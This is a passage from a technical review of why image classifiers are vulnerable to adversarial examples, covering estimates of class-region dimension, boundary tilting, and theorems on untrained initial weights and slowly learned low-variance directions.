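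They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 in the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to the class region rose as the participation ratio fell, from close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise.

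Most of the samples still looked like noise, except for some from the most robust networks. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until the dimension of their class regions falls to roughly that of human concepts.

### The ellipsoid model

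To show why dimension should affect distance, the researchers model a class region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point of the unit cube. The expected squared distance from another random point in the cube is approximately

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Each coordinate of the difference between two random points has a mean square of 1/6, so the n − d directions that lead off the ellipsoid contribute (n − d)/6 to the squared distance. Along the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre. The second term applies only if this distance exceeds the ellipsoid's effective radius R, which is the root mean square of its semi-axes. Salvatore and colleagues drew the semi-axes uniformly between 6 and 30.

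For d = 20, the first term is (3,072 − 20)/6, or about 509, and the second is zero, so the distance is about 22.6. For d = 3,072, the first term is zero and R is 19.3, so the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. Salvatore and colleagues report about 50.

An exact calculation resolves this discrepancy, though the definition of R in the paper's appendix does not. The nearest point on an ellipsoid has coordinates yᵢrᵢ²/(rᵢ² + λ), where y is the outside point, the rᵢ are the semi-axes, and λ is chosen to put the result on the surface. Here λ is about 86 and the squared distance is about 52. The reported value is therefore right, and the printed formula is a poor approximation at this end of the range. The formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere whose radius depends mostly on the long axes, but a random point usually lies outside the ellipsoid along the short ones.

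Even with the correct value, the model explains only a small part of the effect. Going from 20 dimensions to all 3,072 shortens the distance from 22.6 to 7.2. The usual attack limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74, and in the standard network that Paiton and colleagues measured, a change of 0.25 was enough for an attack to succeed on nearly every image. The model's distance of 7.2 is about thirty times larger than that, so something other than dimension has to account for the difference.

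### The estimates may describe the starting images

A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, or 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), because the finite sample lowers it slightly from 3,072. The reported value for the standard CIFAR-10 network is about 3,060, so the measurement barely distinguishes the class region from the noise that the search started with.

We would expect this if the region is close to the noise. The search stops once the network is 90% confident, so each sample is still almost entirely its original noise, and the ratio is near 3,063 whatever the region's shape. In a robust network, the samples travel much further. A squared distance of 600 is more than twice the noise's total variance of 256, so any pattern the samples acquire on the way can dominate the estimate. The correlation between low dimension and long distance is then partly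 a product of the sampling method.

A blogger who reviewed the paper started from images of a single uniform colour instead of noise, and found a participation ratio of about 3 for the class region and a two-neighbour estimate of about 13. A uniform colour has three free values (red, green and blue), so here too the participation ratio roughly matched the dimension of the starting images. The blogger argues that the method is too sensitive to its starting point to support the paper's conclusion, but doesn't claim that 3 is the correct answer. This is an informal check by one person, though the code is public. In an appendix, Salvatore and colleagues did start from photographs, but they used those runs to compare distances.

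*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is also highly sensitive to sample size. For images with 150,528 values, a million samples of pure noise would give a participation ratio of about 131,000, close to the figure for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that their CLIP estimates had not converged at a million samples.

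Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to represent what people recognise as a cat, but people also recognise a cat in a noisy photograph. The blogger added noise, which raised both estimates to around 250, the participation ratio of the most robust networks. A fair comparison would treat people and networks alike and would probably show a much smaller gap.

The two papers' estimates for photographs also differ. For single CIFAR-10 classes, Fort and colleagues gave a participation ratio of 260, while the 2026 paper gave about 10. The later value is more plausible, because Fort and colleagues also found that about 98 principal components hold 90% of the variance, which means the ratio can be at most 98/0.9², or about 121.

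These objections don't affect the evidence that the distances are short, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of dimension. A small change to almost any noise image makes a standard network confident that the image shows a cat. Paiton and colleagues found the boundary similarly close in many directions around real photographs.

### Dimension is not volume

Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a class region of 3,060 dimensions must contain exponentially more images than a human concept does. They didn't measure volume, and a set can have a high participation ratio but no volume. In the earlier example of a row of 100 pixels with exactly one lit, there are only 100 possible images, yet their participation ratio is 99.

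The ellipsoid model shows how unreliable inferring volume from dimension can be. The researchers chose the semi-axes so that the ellipsoid's volume would roughly match their estimate for the standard network's class region. The resulting ellipsoid has a volume of about 10^275, while the cube containing every valid image has a volume of 1.

A class region with a large volume would lie close to nearly every point in the input space. A standard isoperimetric inequality shows that any region filling a tenth of the unit cube lies within about 1.4 of 99% of the cube's points, in any number of dimensions. If the region fills only one part in 10^100, the bound is still only about 9.4. But typical points of the cube look like noise, and photographs occupy such a tiny part of it that they could all be in the remaining 1%.

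Theorems that derive adversarial examples from high dimension depend on how photographs are spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review one by Shafahi and colleagues. It concerns images of a class to which the network assigns less than half of the cube. The chance that such an image is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε is at least

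1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and the chance would exceed 99.999% at ε = 1.74. If U is 10^100, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 8.5.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several resolutions to find out which case is more realistic. As the number of pixels grew, the share of the cube that each class occupied fell exponentially, so U grows and the theorem becomes weaker. Yet adversarial examples became easier to construct at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether this comes from how geometry and data interact or from the networks' architecture.

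*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that the volume of adversarial inputs must be very small, because otherwise random noise would soon produce one. This is true close to an image but not for the whole class region. If a flat boundary lies 0.2 from a CIFAR-10 image, the region beyond it could fill half of the input cube, yet it would take up less than one part in 10^28 of a ball of radius 1 around the image.

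### Whether lower dimension causes robustness

The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, and nobody trained any of them specifically to have low-dimensional class regions. Adversarial training could lower the estimated dimension and raise robust accuracy without the lower dimension causing the higher accuracy. Because adversarial training pushes the boundary away from images, it could also lengthen the path from noise and so reduce the estimate indirectly.

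The individual networks fit a causal account only loosely. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, compared with 0% for the standard network, but its "frog" region still had a participation ratio of 3,016. Its lowest ratio, for "dog", was about 1,400. Robustness therefore improved greatly even though at least one class region kept nearly the maximum dimension.

The reversed correlation of 2022 is not a direct contradiction, because Fort and colleagues measured resistance to random noise and common corruptions, and their slice method responds to the directions a region covers rather than to the variance of samples. Greater width also raised both accuracy and dimension in their WideResNets, which could account for the correlation. But the two results together make it hard to treat effective dimension as a single property that determines robustness. Lowering the dimension with a direct penalty,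 while holding gradient length fixed, would test the causal claim much better than comparing more existing networks.

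## How can a boundary classify every image correctly and still pass close to it?

A classifier's accuracy on real images depends only on where its decision boundary crosses the data manifold. Off the manifold, the boundary can run in any direction without causing an error. If it runs almost parallel to the manifold, it stays close to images that the classifier gets right. Tanay and Griffin (2016) used this possibility to explain adversarial examples in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

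Tanay and Griffin ask why two classes of images can seem both far apart and in contact everywhere. A good network separates cats from dogs almost perfectly, yet a tiny change to nearly any cat image makes the network label it a dog. The usual explanation at the time, from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, was that a linear function of thousands of pixels adds many tiny changes up to a large one. Tanay and Griffin reject this because the score being changed also grows with the number of pixels, and because enlarging handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels made the perturbations no harder to see. They also constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples.

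### Tilt in two dimensions

In the earlier example of cats at (−1, 0) and dogs at (1, 0), the classifiers x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ both make no errors. The boundary of x₁ is 1 away from each class, while the boundary of x₁ + 10x₂ is only about 0.1 away.

Every image has x₂ = 0, so the coefficient of x₂ never affects how an image is classified. If that coefficient is k, the boundary is 1/√(1 + k²) away from each image. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 brings the boundary to within 0.001 of every cat and dog, and accuracy is still 100%. The problem can't be detected with test images, because they lie on the same line as the training images.

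### Mirror images and the deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin generalise this to any linear classifier with two classes. Let c be the unit vector at right angles to the boundary and d(x) the signed distance of an image x from it. The mirror image of x is its reflection in the boundary:

M(x) = x − 2d(x)c

Reflecting an image across the boundary gives the nearest image that the classifier places in the other class with equal confidence. Tanay and Griffin say that a classifier has no adversarial examples if reflection turns each class exactly into the other, because the reflected image is then always a genuine member of the other class.

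Their artificial image classes meet this condition. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Reflection therefore turns black into white and leaves the noise unchanged.

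Real classes almost never meet the condition, so Tanay and Griffin also measure how badly a classifier fails it. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average images of the two classes. The nearest-centroid classifier assigns each image to the class with the closer average. Its boundary is the plane halfway between m₁ and m₂, and it is the only boundary that reflects one average onto the other. Adversarial strength is

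s = arctan( ‖m₂ − M(m₁)‖ / ‖m₁ − M(m₁)‖ )

It is 0 if the reflection of m₁ lands on m₂, and it approaches 90° as the reflection approaches m₁ itself.

If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, s is the angle δ between c and the line from m₁ to m₂, which Tanay and Griffin call the deviation angle. Reflection in a plane through the midpoint preserves distance from the midpoint, so m₁, M(m₁) and m₂ lie on a circle with diameter m₁m₂, and the triangle they form has a right angle at M(m₁). If the averages are 2D apart, the triangle's two shorter sides are 2D cos δ and 2D sin δ, and their ratio is tan δ. The distance from either average to the boundary is D cos δ.

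In the two-dimensional example, the mirror image of a cat is at about (−0.98, 0.20), far from the dogs, and the deviation angle is 84°. When the boundary is away from the midpoint, one class has stronger adversarial examples than the other. Tanay and Griffin's printed formula for this case swaps the two classes relative to their derivation, which makes no difference at the midpoint.

Strength measures the boundary distance relative to the largest distance possible for those class averages, so a classifier with δ = 0 can still be fragile if the averages are close together.

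### How much tilt the data allow

To show that strength can grow without loss of accuracy, Tanay and Griffin tilt a boundary along a direction z perpendicular to the line between the averages. If the original boundary is the nearest-centroid boundary, the deviation angle δ equals the tilt angle θ. If the original boundary already deviates by an angle φ in some other direction, cos δ = cos θ cos φ. In both cases, δ approaches 90° as θ approaches 90°.

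If the data do not vary along z, tilting the boundary multiplies every image's score by the same positive number, so no classification changes. Tilting can therefore bring the boundary as close to the class averages as one likes.

If the data vary slightly along z, tilting has a cost. Tanay and Griffin calculate it for a single bell-shaped cloud of data centred on the boundary, which is a demanding case because many points lie near the boundary. If r is the standard deviation along z divided by the standard deviation across the untilted boundary, a tilt of θ changes the answer for a share

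(1/π) arctan(r tan θ)

of the points. The table applies this formula with r = 0.001.

| Tilt | Distance from class averages, relative to no tilt | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.03% |
| 81° | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 1.8% |
| 89.9° | 0.0017 | 17% |

A boundary can therefore come more than fifty times closer while changing fewer than 2% of answers. But it can come arbitrarily close without changing any answers only if the data don't vary at all in some direction. As a rough general limit, Tanay and Griffin say that an accurate boundary must be more than about one standard deviation from the class average, measured along c, because otherwise many members of the class would fall on the wrong side.

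### A taxonomy based on what the tilt achieves

The nearest-centroid classifier has the smallest deviation angle but usually not the lowest error rate. Tanay and Griffin therefore compare it with the most accurate linear classifier, choosing the least tilted one if several are equally accurate. They call the most accurate classifier's boundary the label boundary and divide adversarial examples into three types.

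- **Type 0** affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself.
- **Type 1** affects classifiers that deviate from it by no more than the label boundary does. Here the extra vulnerability can be the price of higher accuracy.
- **Type 2** affects classifiers that deviate by more than the label boundary. Another linear classifier is at least as accurate and less vulnerable, so the extra tilt achieves nothing.

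Type 1 examples are not necessarily weak, because the label boundary itself is steeply tilted when the most useful information lies in directions of low variance.

### Linear classifiers with strong and weak regularization

Tanay and Griffin tested the theory with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Regularization allows some training points to be too close to the boundary, or on the wrong side, so that the gap to the rest can be wider.

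They first replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. No classifier can do better than guess on those images, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. A regularized SVM reached a training error of 2.2% and deviated by only 3°. Without regularization, the SVM separated all the training images, including the noise, and deviated by 87°.

The distance between the class averages, calculated from the pixel values, is about 67. A boundary through the midpoint is therefore about 34 from each average at a deviation of 3°, but only 1.6 at 87°. The unregularized SVM tilted so far because it maximised the gap around the few images that were hardest to separate, and the direction that separated those images hardly separated the class averages. The resulting perturbations were faint and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs.

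The second test was to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST at seven levels of regularization. The deviation angle rose steadily from 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest. For a boundary through the midpoint between the class averages, that change would bring it about eight times closer to them. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero and test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

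Tanay and Griffin also split each SVM's weights according to how much the digits vary in each direction. With moderate regularization, the boundary leaned mostly along high-variance directions, and the SVM improved. Weakening the regularization made the boundary lean more along low-variance directions, and the SVM overfitted. The boundary never leaned along directions with no variance, because a classifier can't use those directions to fit difficult training images. The two-dimensional example therefore shows a boundary that is possible given the data, but a different mechanism would have to produce it.

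*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) explains regularization in similar terms. When regularization is weak, training an SVM or logistic regression mainly reduces how far misplaced training points lie beyond the boundary. When it is strong, training mainly increases the average distance from the boundary to the two class averages. For fixed class averages, that distance depends only on the boundary's tilt.

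The link between tilt and overfitting is weaker than the regularization results suggest. Tanay and Griffin also trained regularized SVMs on rescaled digits and then converted the weights back to ordinary pixels. When every pixel was rescaled to the same variance, the test error was 1.2% and the deviation 86°. After PCA whitening, which gives every principal component the same variance, the test error was 1.5% and the deviation about 90°. A change of length 10⁻¹⁸ was then enough to alter the answer, because whitening magnified the traces of variance that rounding errors had left in directions that should have had none.

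Both SVMs were more tilted than any of those trained on ordinary pixels, yet slightly more accurate on test digits. Steep tilt therefore doesn't have to reduce test accuracy. In these two cases, the tilt came from the scale on which the SVM's weights were measured.

### The step to deep networks

Tanay and Griffin conjecture that adversarial examples for deep networks are also type 2, caused by overfitting and a non-linear version of tilting. Their main evidence is that the perturbations look similar. They say they do not know how to regularize deep networks adequately, or whether it is possible. A weight penalty limits tilt in an SVM because the weights act directly on pixels, whereas most of a deep network's weights act on the outputs of earlier layers.

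The theory also has no clear equivalent for curved boundaries, which change direction from point to point and so have no single deviation angle. A single tilted plane also could not produce the fifty orthogonal adversarial directions that Paiton and colleagues found around each image. They list the relation between adversarial directions, curvature and overfitting as a question for future research, citing Tanay and Griffin.

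Deep networks can be vulnerable in this way. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, made the linear layers of already trained networks more sensitive to low-variance components of the data. This created new adversarial directions without affecting test performance. They also made CIFAR-10 networks respond to a chosen invisible signal by tampering with as little as 0.1% of the training data. Both experiments show that accuracy on clean images is a poor check for tilt, but they don't show that ordinary training produces tilt.

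Overfitting is the least convincing part of the conjecture. Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moved closer to the images while test error was still falling. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives further evidence that low-variance directions contain real information about the classes. Removing the first 512 principal components from CIFAR-10 leaves about 2% of the variance, yet a network trained on this remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. A network that relies on such directions may therefore be using patterns that also hold for new images.

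That doesn't make the tilt necessary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks rely heavily on fine patterns that they could mostly do without. Much of the tilt in deep networks could therefore come from information that is genuine but largely redundant. Tanay and Griffin's taxonomy fits this case badly. They classify a tilt by whether a less tilted classifier could do as well, but their explanation of type 2 assumes that the tilt comes from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

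Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, attribute the problem to too little training rather than overfitting. In their account, gradient descent learns low-variance directions slowly, so a network can become accurate long before its boundary is far enough from the images to resist attack. They trained small convolutional networks on unperturbed images for far longer than usual. Accuracy on clean images soon levelled off, but accuracy under PGD attack kept rising, reaching about 60% at ε = 8/255 after 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10.

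If overfitting caused the vulnerability, longer training should make it worse. But 60% is implausibly high for training without adversarial examples, since none of the methods in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison kept more than 51.1% under the strongest attack. The training loss was also close to zero, which can leave PGD almost no gradient to follow. Gradient masking could explain much of the result, and testing with gradient-free attacks would help to settle whether it does. Networks with batch normalization, a common step that rescales the outputs of each layer, didn't improve with longer training.

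Researchers have not agreed that tilting is the explanation. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, listed it among six hypotheses and noted that none had unanimous support. They also reversed the theory in their summary, writing that the necessary perturbation shrinks as the tilt decreases.

### Does adversarial training remove the tilt?

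If tilt makes networks vulnerable, a successful defence should reduce it. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training reduces tilt. They wanted to explain why the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks, displayed as pictures, often show recognisable parts of the object, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. The gradient is generally at right angles to the decision boundary, so it points off the data manifold if the boundary tilts along low-variance directions, and along the manifold towards the other class if it does not.

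To test whether perturbed images stay near the manifold, Kim and colleagues trained a VAE-GAN on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is an image generator with an encoder, which compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds an image from the list. The list had 10 numbers for the two greyscale datasets and 128 for CIFAR-10. The rebuilt image served as the projection onto the manifold, and the distance between an image and its projection,

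‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖

measured how far the image was from the manifold.

On all three datasets, perturbed images were closer to their projections if the attacked network had been adversarially trained. Training against stronger attacks reduced the distance further. Kim and colleagues show the distributions of these distances but do not give averages, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

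The perturbations were far larger than an attacker needs to fool a standard CIFAR-10 network. Their L2 limit was 12 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or 6 on the scale used here. The experiment therefore shows where the gradient leads over a long distance, which may differ from the direction of the nearest boundary. The distance to the projection also depends on what the generator can produce, because any noisy image will be far from the manifold of a decoder that can't reproduce fine noise.

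Kim and colleagues observed tilt directly only in two dimensions. They trained small networks to separate two long, thin clouds of points. The ordinary network's boundary leaned along the thin direction, and its adversarial examples left the clouds. Adversarial training turned the boundary upright, more so when the attack was stronger, and the perturbed points then moved towards the other cloud. The ordinary network classified every test point correctly, so its tilt did not show up as overfitting. They leave a theoretical justification and deeper tests on image networks to future work.

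Later research supports their observation about gradients. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) show theoretically that a network's gradients lie approximately on the data manifold if the network is more robust to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. They confirm this pattern in networks trained adversarially, with a gradient penalty, or with randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs. This fits the conjecture that adversarial training removes tilt, but it concerns a network's sensitivity in different directions and does not measure the angle of the boundary.

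Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did in the curvature experiments. This is harder to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's view that the tilt is useless. Removing a type 2 tilt should not lower accuracy, and in their MNIST experiment, moderate regularization reduced both the tilt and the test error. Adversarial training may remove useful sensitivity along with the useless kind, or much of the tilt in deep networks may be type 1, which helps them classify ordinary images.

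## Why does training leave networks sensitive to directions the data do not use?

In Tanay and Griffin's experiments on boundary tilting, the decision boundaries of support vector machines never tilted along directions in which the digits did not vary at all. Those of neural networks can, because the weights start at random values and training never changes some of them. Melamed and colleagues proved two theorems about this for small networks, following up an observation behind the dimpled manifold model that the decision boundary stays close to the data manifold.

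### Weights that keep their starting values

Melamed and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and one output:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. Each wᵢ is a list of n weights, one per pixel value, which start as random numbers with variance 1/n. Each uᵢ stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, so training changes only the wᵢ. The training images all lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace that contains the all-zero image, and ℓ = n − d is its codimension.

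The output depends on wᵢ only through the product wᵢ·x, so the gradient with respect to wᵢ for each training image x is a multiple of x. Since every x lies in the subspace, so does every change to wᵢ. The part of wᵢ at right angles to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the output for images in the subspace, but it can change the output when a perturbation moves an image out of it.

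The gradient theorem gives a lower limit on the resulting slope. Suppose k of the m neurons are active at an image x in the subspace, meaning that wᵢ·x is at least zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of ∇N(x) that points off the subspace has length at least

√(kℓ / (2mn))

That part of the gradient is the sum of the active neurons' leftover weights, each multiplied by uᵢ. Whether a neuron is active at x depends only on the part of its weights inside the subspace, so the leftover weights of the active neurons are still independent random vectors. The squared length of the weighted sum averages kℓ/(mn), and when the number of dimensions is large, it is very unlikely to fall below half of that.

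For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072. If the subspace is spanned by the 216 principal components that hold 95% of the variance, ℓ is 2,856. With half of the neurons active, the lower limit on the slope is 0.48. This limit depends only weakly on the dimension of the subspace. It would be 0.50 for d = 26 and 0.35 if the data filled half of all directions.

A steep slope at x doesn't guarantee that the output keeps falling until it changes sign. The perturbation theorem shows that it can. For an image with a positive output, the perturbation adds up the leftover weights of all neurons with a negative uᵢ and subtracts those of all neurons with a positive uᵢ. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so this step raises the input of each negative neuron and lowers the input of each positive one, with little interference between neurons. It changes the sign of the output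 at a length of at most

8√2 |N(x)| (m/k′) √(n/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose uᵢ has the opposite sign to N(x). For an image with a negative output, the step runs the other way. The direction is otherwise the same for every image, so this is a universal perturbation, and it does not require the boundary to curve.

### What the theorems imply for practical networks

The perturbation theorem holds only if the interference between neurons is small, which limits the width of the network:

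ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²n)

For CIFAR-10, the right-hand side is about 2,730 with 8 hidden neurons and 3,180 with 9, so the theorem covers networks with at most 8. Data that occupied fewer dimensions wouldn't raise this limit, because ℓ can't exceed 3,072, the number of input dimensions. For full-size ImageNet photographs, the limit is about 200 neurons. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and the gradient theorem doesn't need it.

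The guaranteed perturbation is also long. If a quarter of all neurons are active and have the opposite sign to the output, the upper limit on its length is about 47 times |N(x)|. By comparison, the largest possible change to a CIFAR-10 image, from all black to all white, has length 55. The limit is this large mostly because of slack in the proof. With typical values in place of worst cases, moving a distance of about twice |N(x)| in the same direction would change the output's sign, as long as the same neurons stayed active.

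Melamed and colleagues argue that for images on the margin, where the output is smallest, training effectively stops once the output reaches about (log n)². When n is very large, this is much less than √n, which is roughly the length of an image with n pixel values around 1. For CIFAR-10, (log n)² is about 64 and √n is about 55, so the argument does not apply to images of that size.

A rough calculation suggests that leftover weights in a network of this kind are too weak to explain the vulnerability of real image classifiers. A network that is 95% confident has an output of about 2.9, so at a constant slope of 0.48 the boundary would be about 6 away. In the standard network that Paiton and colleagues measured, the boundary was 0.25 or less away for nearly every image. Deeper networks may amplify the leftover weights, but neither theorem covers deeper networks.

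The theorems differ from practice in several other assumptions. They cover ordinary and stochastic gradient descent but not Adam, a popular variant that rescales each weight's step separately and can move weights out of the data subspace. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a pixel that never varies has no first-layer weights of its own. Real data also rarely lie exactly in a subspace. The assumption holds for the corner pixels of MNIST, which are black in every digit, but not for the minor directions of CIFAR-10, because the weights along them receive some training.

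The theorems show that a network can be accurate on all the data and still respond strongly to directions the data never use, purely because of how it was initialised. They don't establish that this is why deep networks misclassify slightly altered photographs.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover weights cause the sensitivity, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the off-subspace gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Reducing β from the usual 1/√n to 1/(n√2) keeps the gradient below 1/√n. For CIFAR-10, this makes β 78 times smaller and keeps the gradient below about 0.018.

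L2 regularization, or weight decay, shrinks the weight components that remain from initialization in directions the data do not use. The data contribute no gradient in these directions, so each step multiplies the components by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. After T steps, they are (1 − ηλ)^T times their original size.

The researchers first trained networks on seven points along a line in a plane. With default settings, the decision boundary was only a short distance from the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary farther away. The same happened in a five-layer network with all layers trained, a case the theorems do not cover.

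They then projected MNIST digits onto 32 principal components, trained three-layer networks with progressively smaller starting weights in the first layer, and attacked 200 digits with PGD. Smaller starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for off-subspace and unrestricted attacks, but barely changed it for attacks within the subspace. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates beyond two layers, although the projection guaranteed that the digits lay exactly in a subspace.

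Ordinary training already includes weight decay. With a learning rate η = 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient λ = 0.0005, both common for CIFAR-10, and 391 steps per epoch, leftover weights shrink to about a seventh of their starting size in 100 epochs. Networks trained this way are still easy to fool, which is another reason to doubt that leftover weights are the main cause.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) raise a related objection in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. Under the logistic loss, the trained weights keep growing throughout training, so the leftover weights make up a share of the total that shrinks toward zero. On this view, the vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues describe results from stopping early and starting with large weights. Haldar and colleagues accept that this vulnerability can matter in practice, because training always stops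 at some point. The growth is very slow, since each extra unit of output cuts the loss gradient by a factor of about 2.7. But in their simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly, and they look for a cause that would remain after full training.

### Sensitivity that training adds

Haldar and colleagues assume that the data form several flat clusters, each shifted by a small random offset. The offsets point mostly off the shared subspace and differ from cluster to cluster, so they carry accidental information about the classes, which training builds into the weights. For example, if one cluster of dog photographs happens to have slightly brighter corners than the cat photographs, the network can learn to respond to corner brightness, which a person would ignore.

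They prove that a fully trained network with one hidden layer classifies new examples from these clusters correctly but remains vulnerable to both on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations. As the gap between the input dimension and the intrinsic dimension grows, their upper limit on the size of the off-manifold perturbation shrinks towards zero in the L-infinity norm. In the L2 norm, the limit levels off at a length comparable to or somewhat longer than that of the on-manifold perturbation, so the theorem doesn't show that off-manifold attacks are shorter in that norm. The L-infinity limit shrinks mainly because the same L2 length, spread over more pixels, changes each pixel less.

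The theorem also requires far more intrinsic dimensions than images seem to have. For two clusters, it assumes that the codimension times τ² exceeds about 2,870, where τ² is the variance of the offsets along each axis. Since τ² must also be of order d/n, the intrinsic dimension d must be in the thousands. Haldar and colleagues themselves estimate that CIFAR-10 has between 9 and 32 intrinsic dimensions.

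Their experiments are more relevant. In one, they added a border of uniform grey pixels to MNIST digits and trained convolutional networks on the bordered images. A border three pixels wide raises the number of inputs from 784 to 1,156 without adding information or changing the distance between any two digits. As the border widened, the change needed to fool the network became smaller, until its L2 length levelled off as predicted. Fashion-MNIST images gave a similar pattern in the L-infinity norm. Since the digits stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that unused pixels make a network more vulnerable.

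They also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at widths of 64, 128 and 320 pixels. As resolution increased, the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, but the networks became more vulnerable. This comparison is less well controlled because the attack limit was in the L-infinity norm, which allows a change five times as long in L2 norm at 320 pixels as at 64. The longer change alone could explain the result.

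### Directions that training reaches late

Real images vary along most directions, but only slightly. Haldar and colleagues calculate how slowly gradient descent learns such directions in the later study, where they attribute vulnerability to too little training.

The more the data vary along a direction, the more sharply the loss curves with respect to the corresponding weight. Gradient descent uses one step size for every direction, and that step must be small enough for the most sharply curved one, so progress along low-variance directions is slow. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, the number of steps needed grows as (σ∥/σ⊥)², where σ∥ and σ⊥ are the standard deviations along the high-variance and low-variance directions.

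In CIFAR-10, an average direction among the first 216 principal components has about 250 times the variance of an average direction among the rest. If the number of steps needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its variance, training would take about 250 times as many steps to learn the remaining directions as the first 216.

The delay is harmful only if the classes overlap along the high-variance directions. In the paper's example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird can have shorter wings than a large insect. The presence of a beak distinguishes birds from insects in those cases, but it varies much less than wing length. A classifier quickly reaches a low loss by using wing length and then takes much longer to make full use of the beak. In the meantime, it may classify every example correctly with a boundary that runs close to the hummingbirds.

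In this account, slow training leaves the network responding too weakly to directions that carry information, whereas in Melamed and colleagues' account, leftover weights make it respond too strongly to directions that carry none. Both could happen in the same network along different directions.

In the mathematical model, the required overlap between the classes is unlikely in many dimensions. Each class fills a cube along the high-variance (fast) directions. If the two cubes overlap by half their width in each of 20 directions, only about one example in a million lies in the overlap, so the network could learn almost everything from the fast directions. The slow directions would matter only if the cubes overlapped almost completely in each fast direction or the classes had a more complicated shape.

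Haldar and colleagues used KFAC, which adapts the step to an estimate of the curvature, to speed up training along the slow directions. After up to 1,000 epochs on unperturbed images, robust accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.3 was about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST, and it rose faster than with Adam alone. Gradient masking could explain much of the apparent gain, as with their CIFAR-10 result.

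They also suggest that adversarial training works because perturbing the training images makes them vary more along low-variance directions, so gradient descent learns those directions sooner.

### Curved data

Melamed and colleagues list curved manifolds as an open problem. These are difficult because ℓ in their theorems counts only the directions outside the flat subspace that the data span, and far more directions can lead off a curved manifold. In the earlier example of a row of 100 pixels with exactly one lit, the intrinsic dimension is 1, but the images together use all 100 directions. Training can therefore change every weight, so any sensitivity to directions that lead off the manifold at one image would have to come from training on other images.

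Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied an intermediate case. They took two concentric circles in a plane, of radius 1 and 3, and added more and more coordinates that were zero for every point. The circles are curved, but the weights on the added coordinates receive no training, as in the theorems of Melamed and colleagues. The networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew.

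Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each adversarial perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The table shows the share of perturbations within 10° of those directions and the share expected for random noise.

| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

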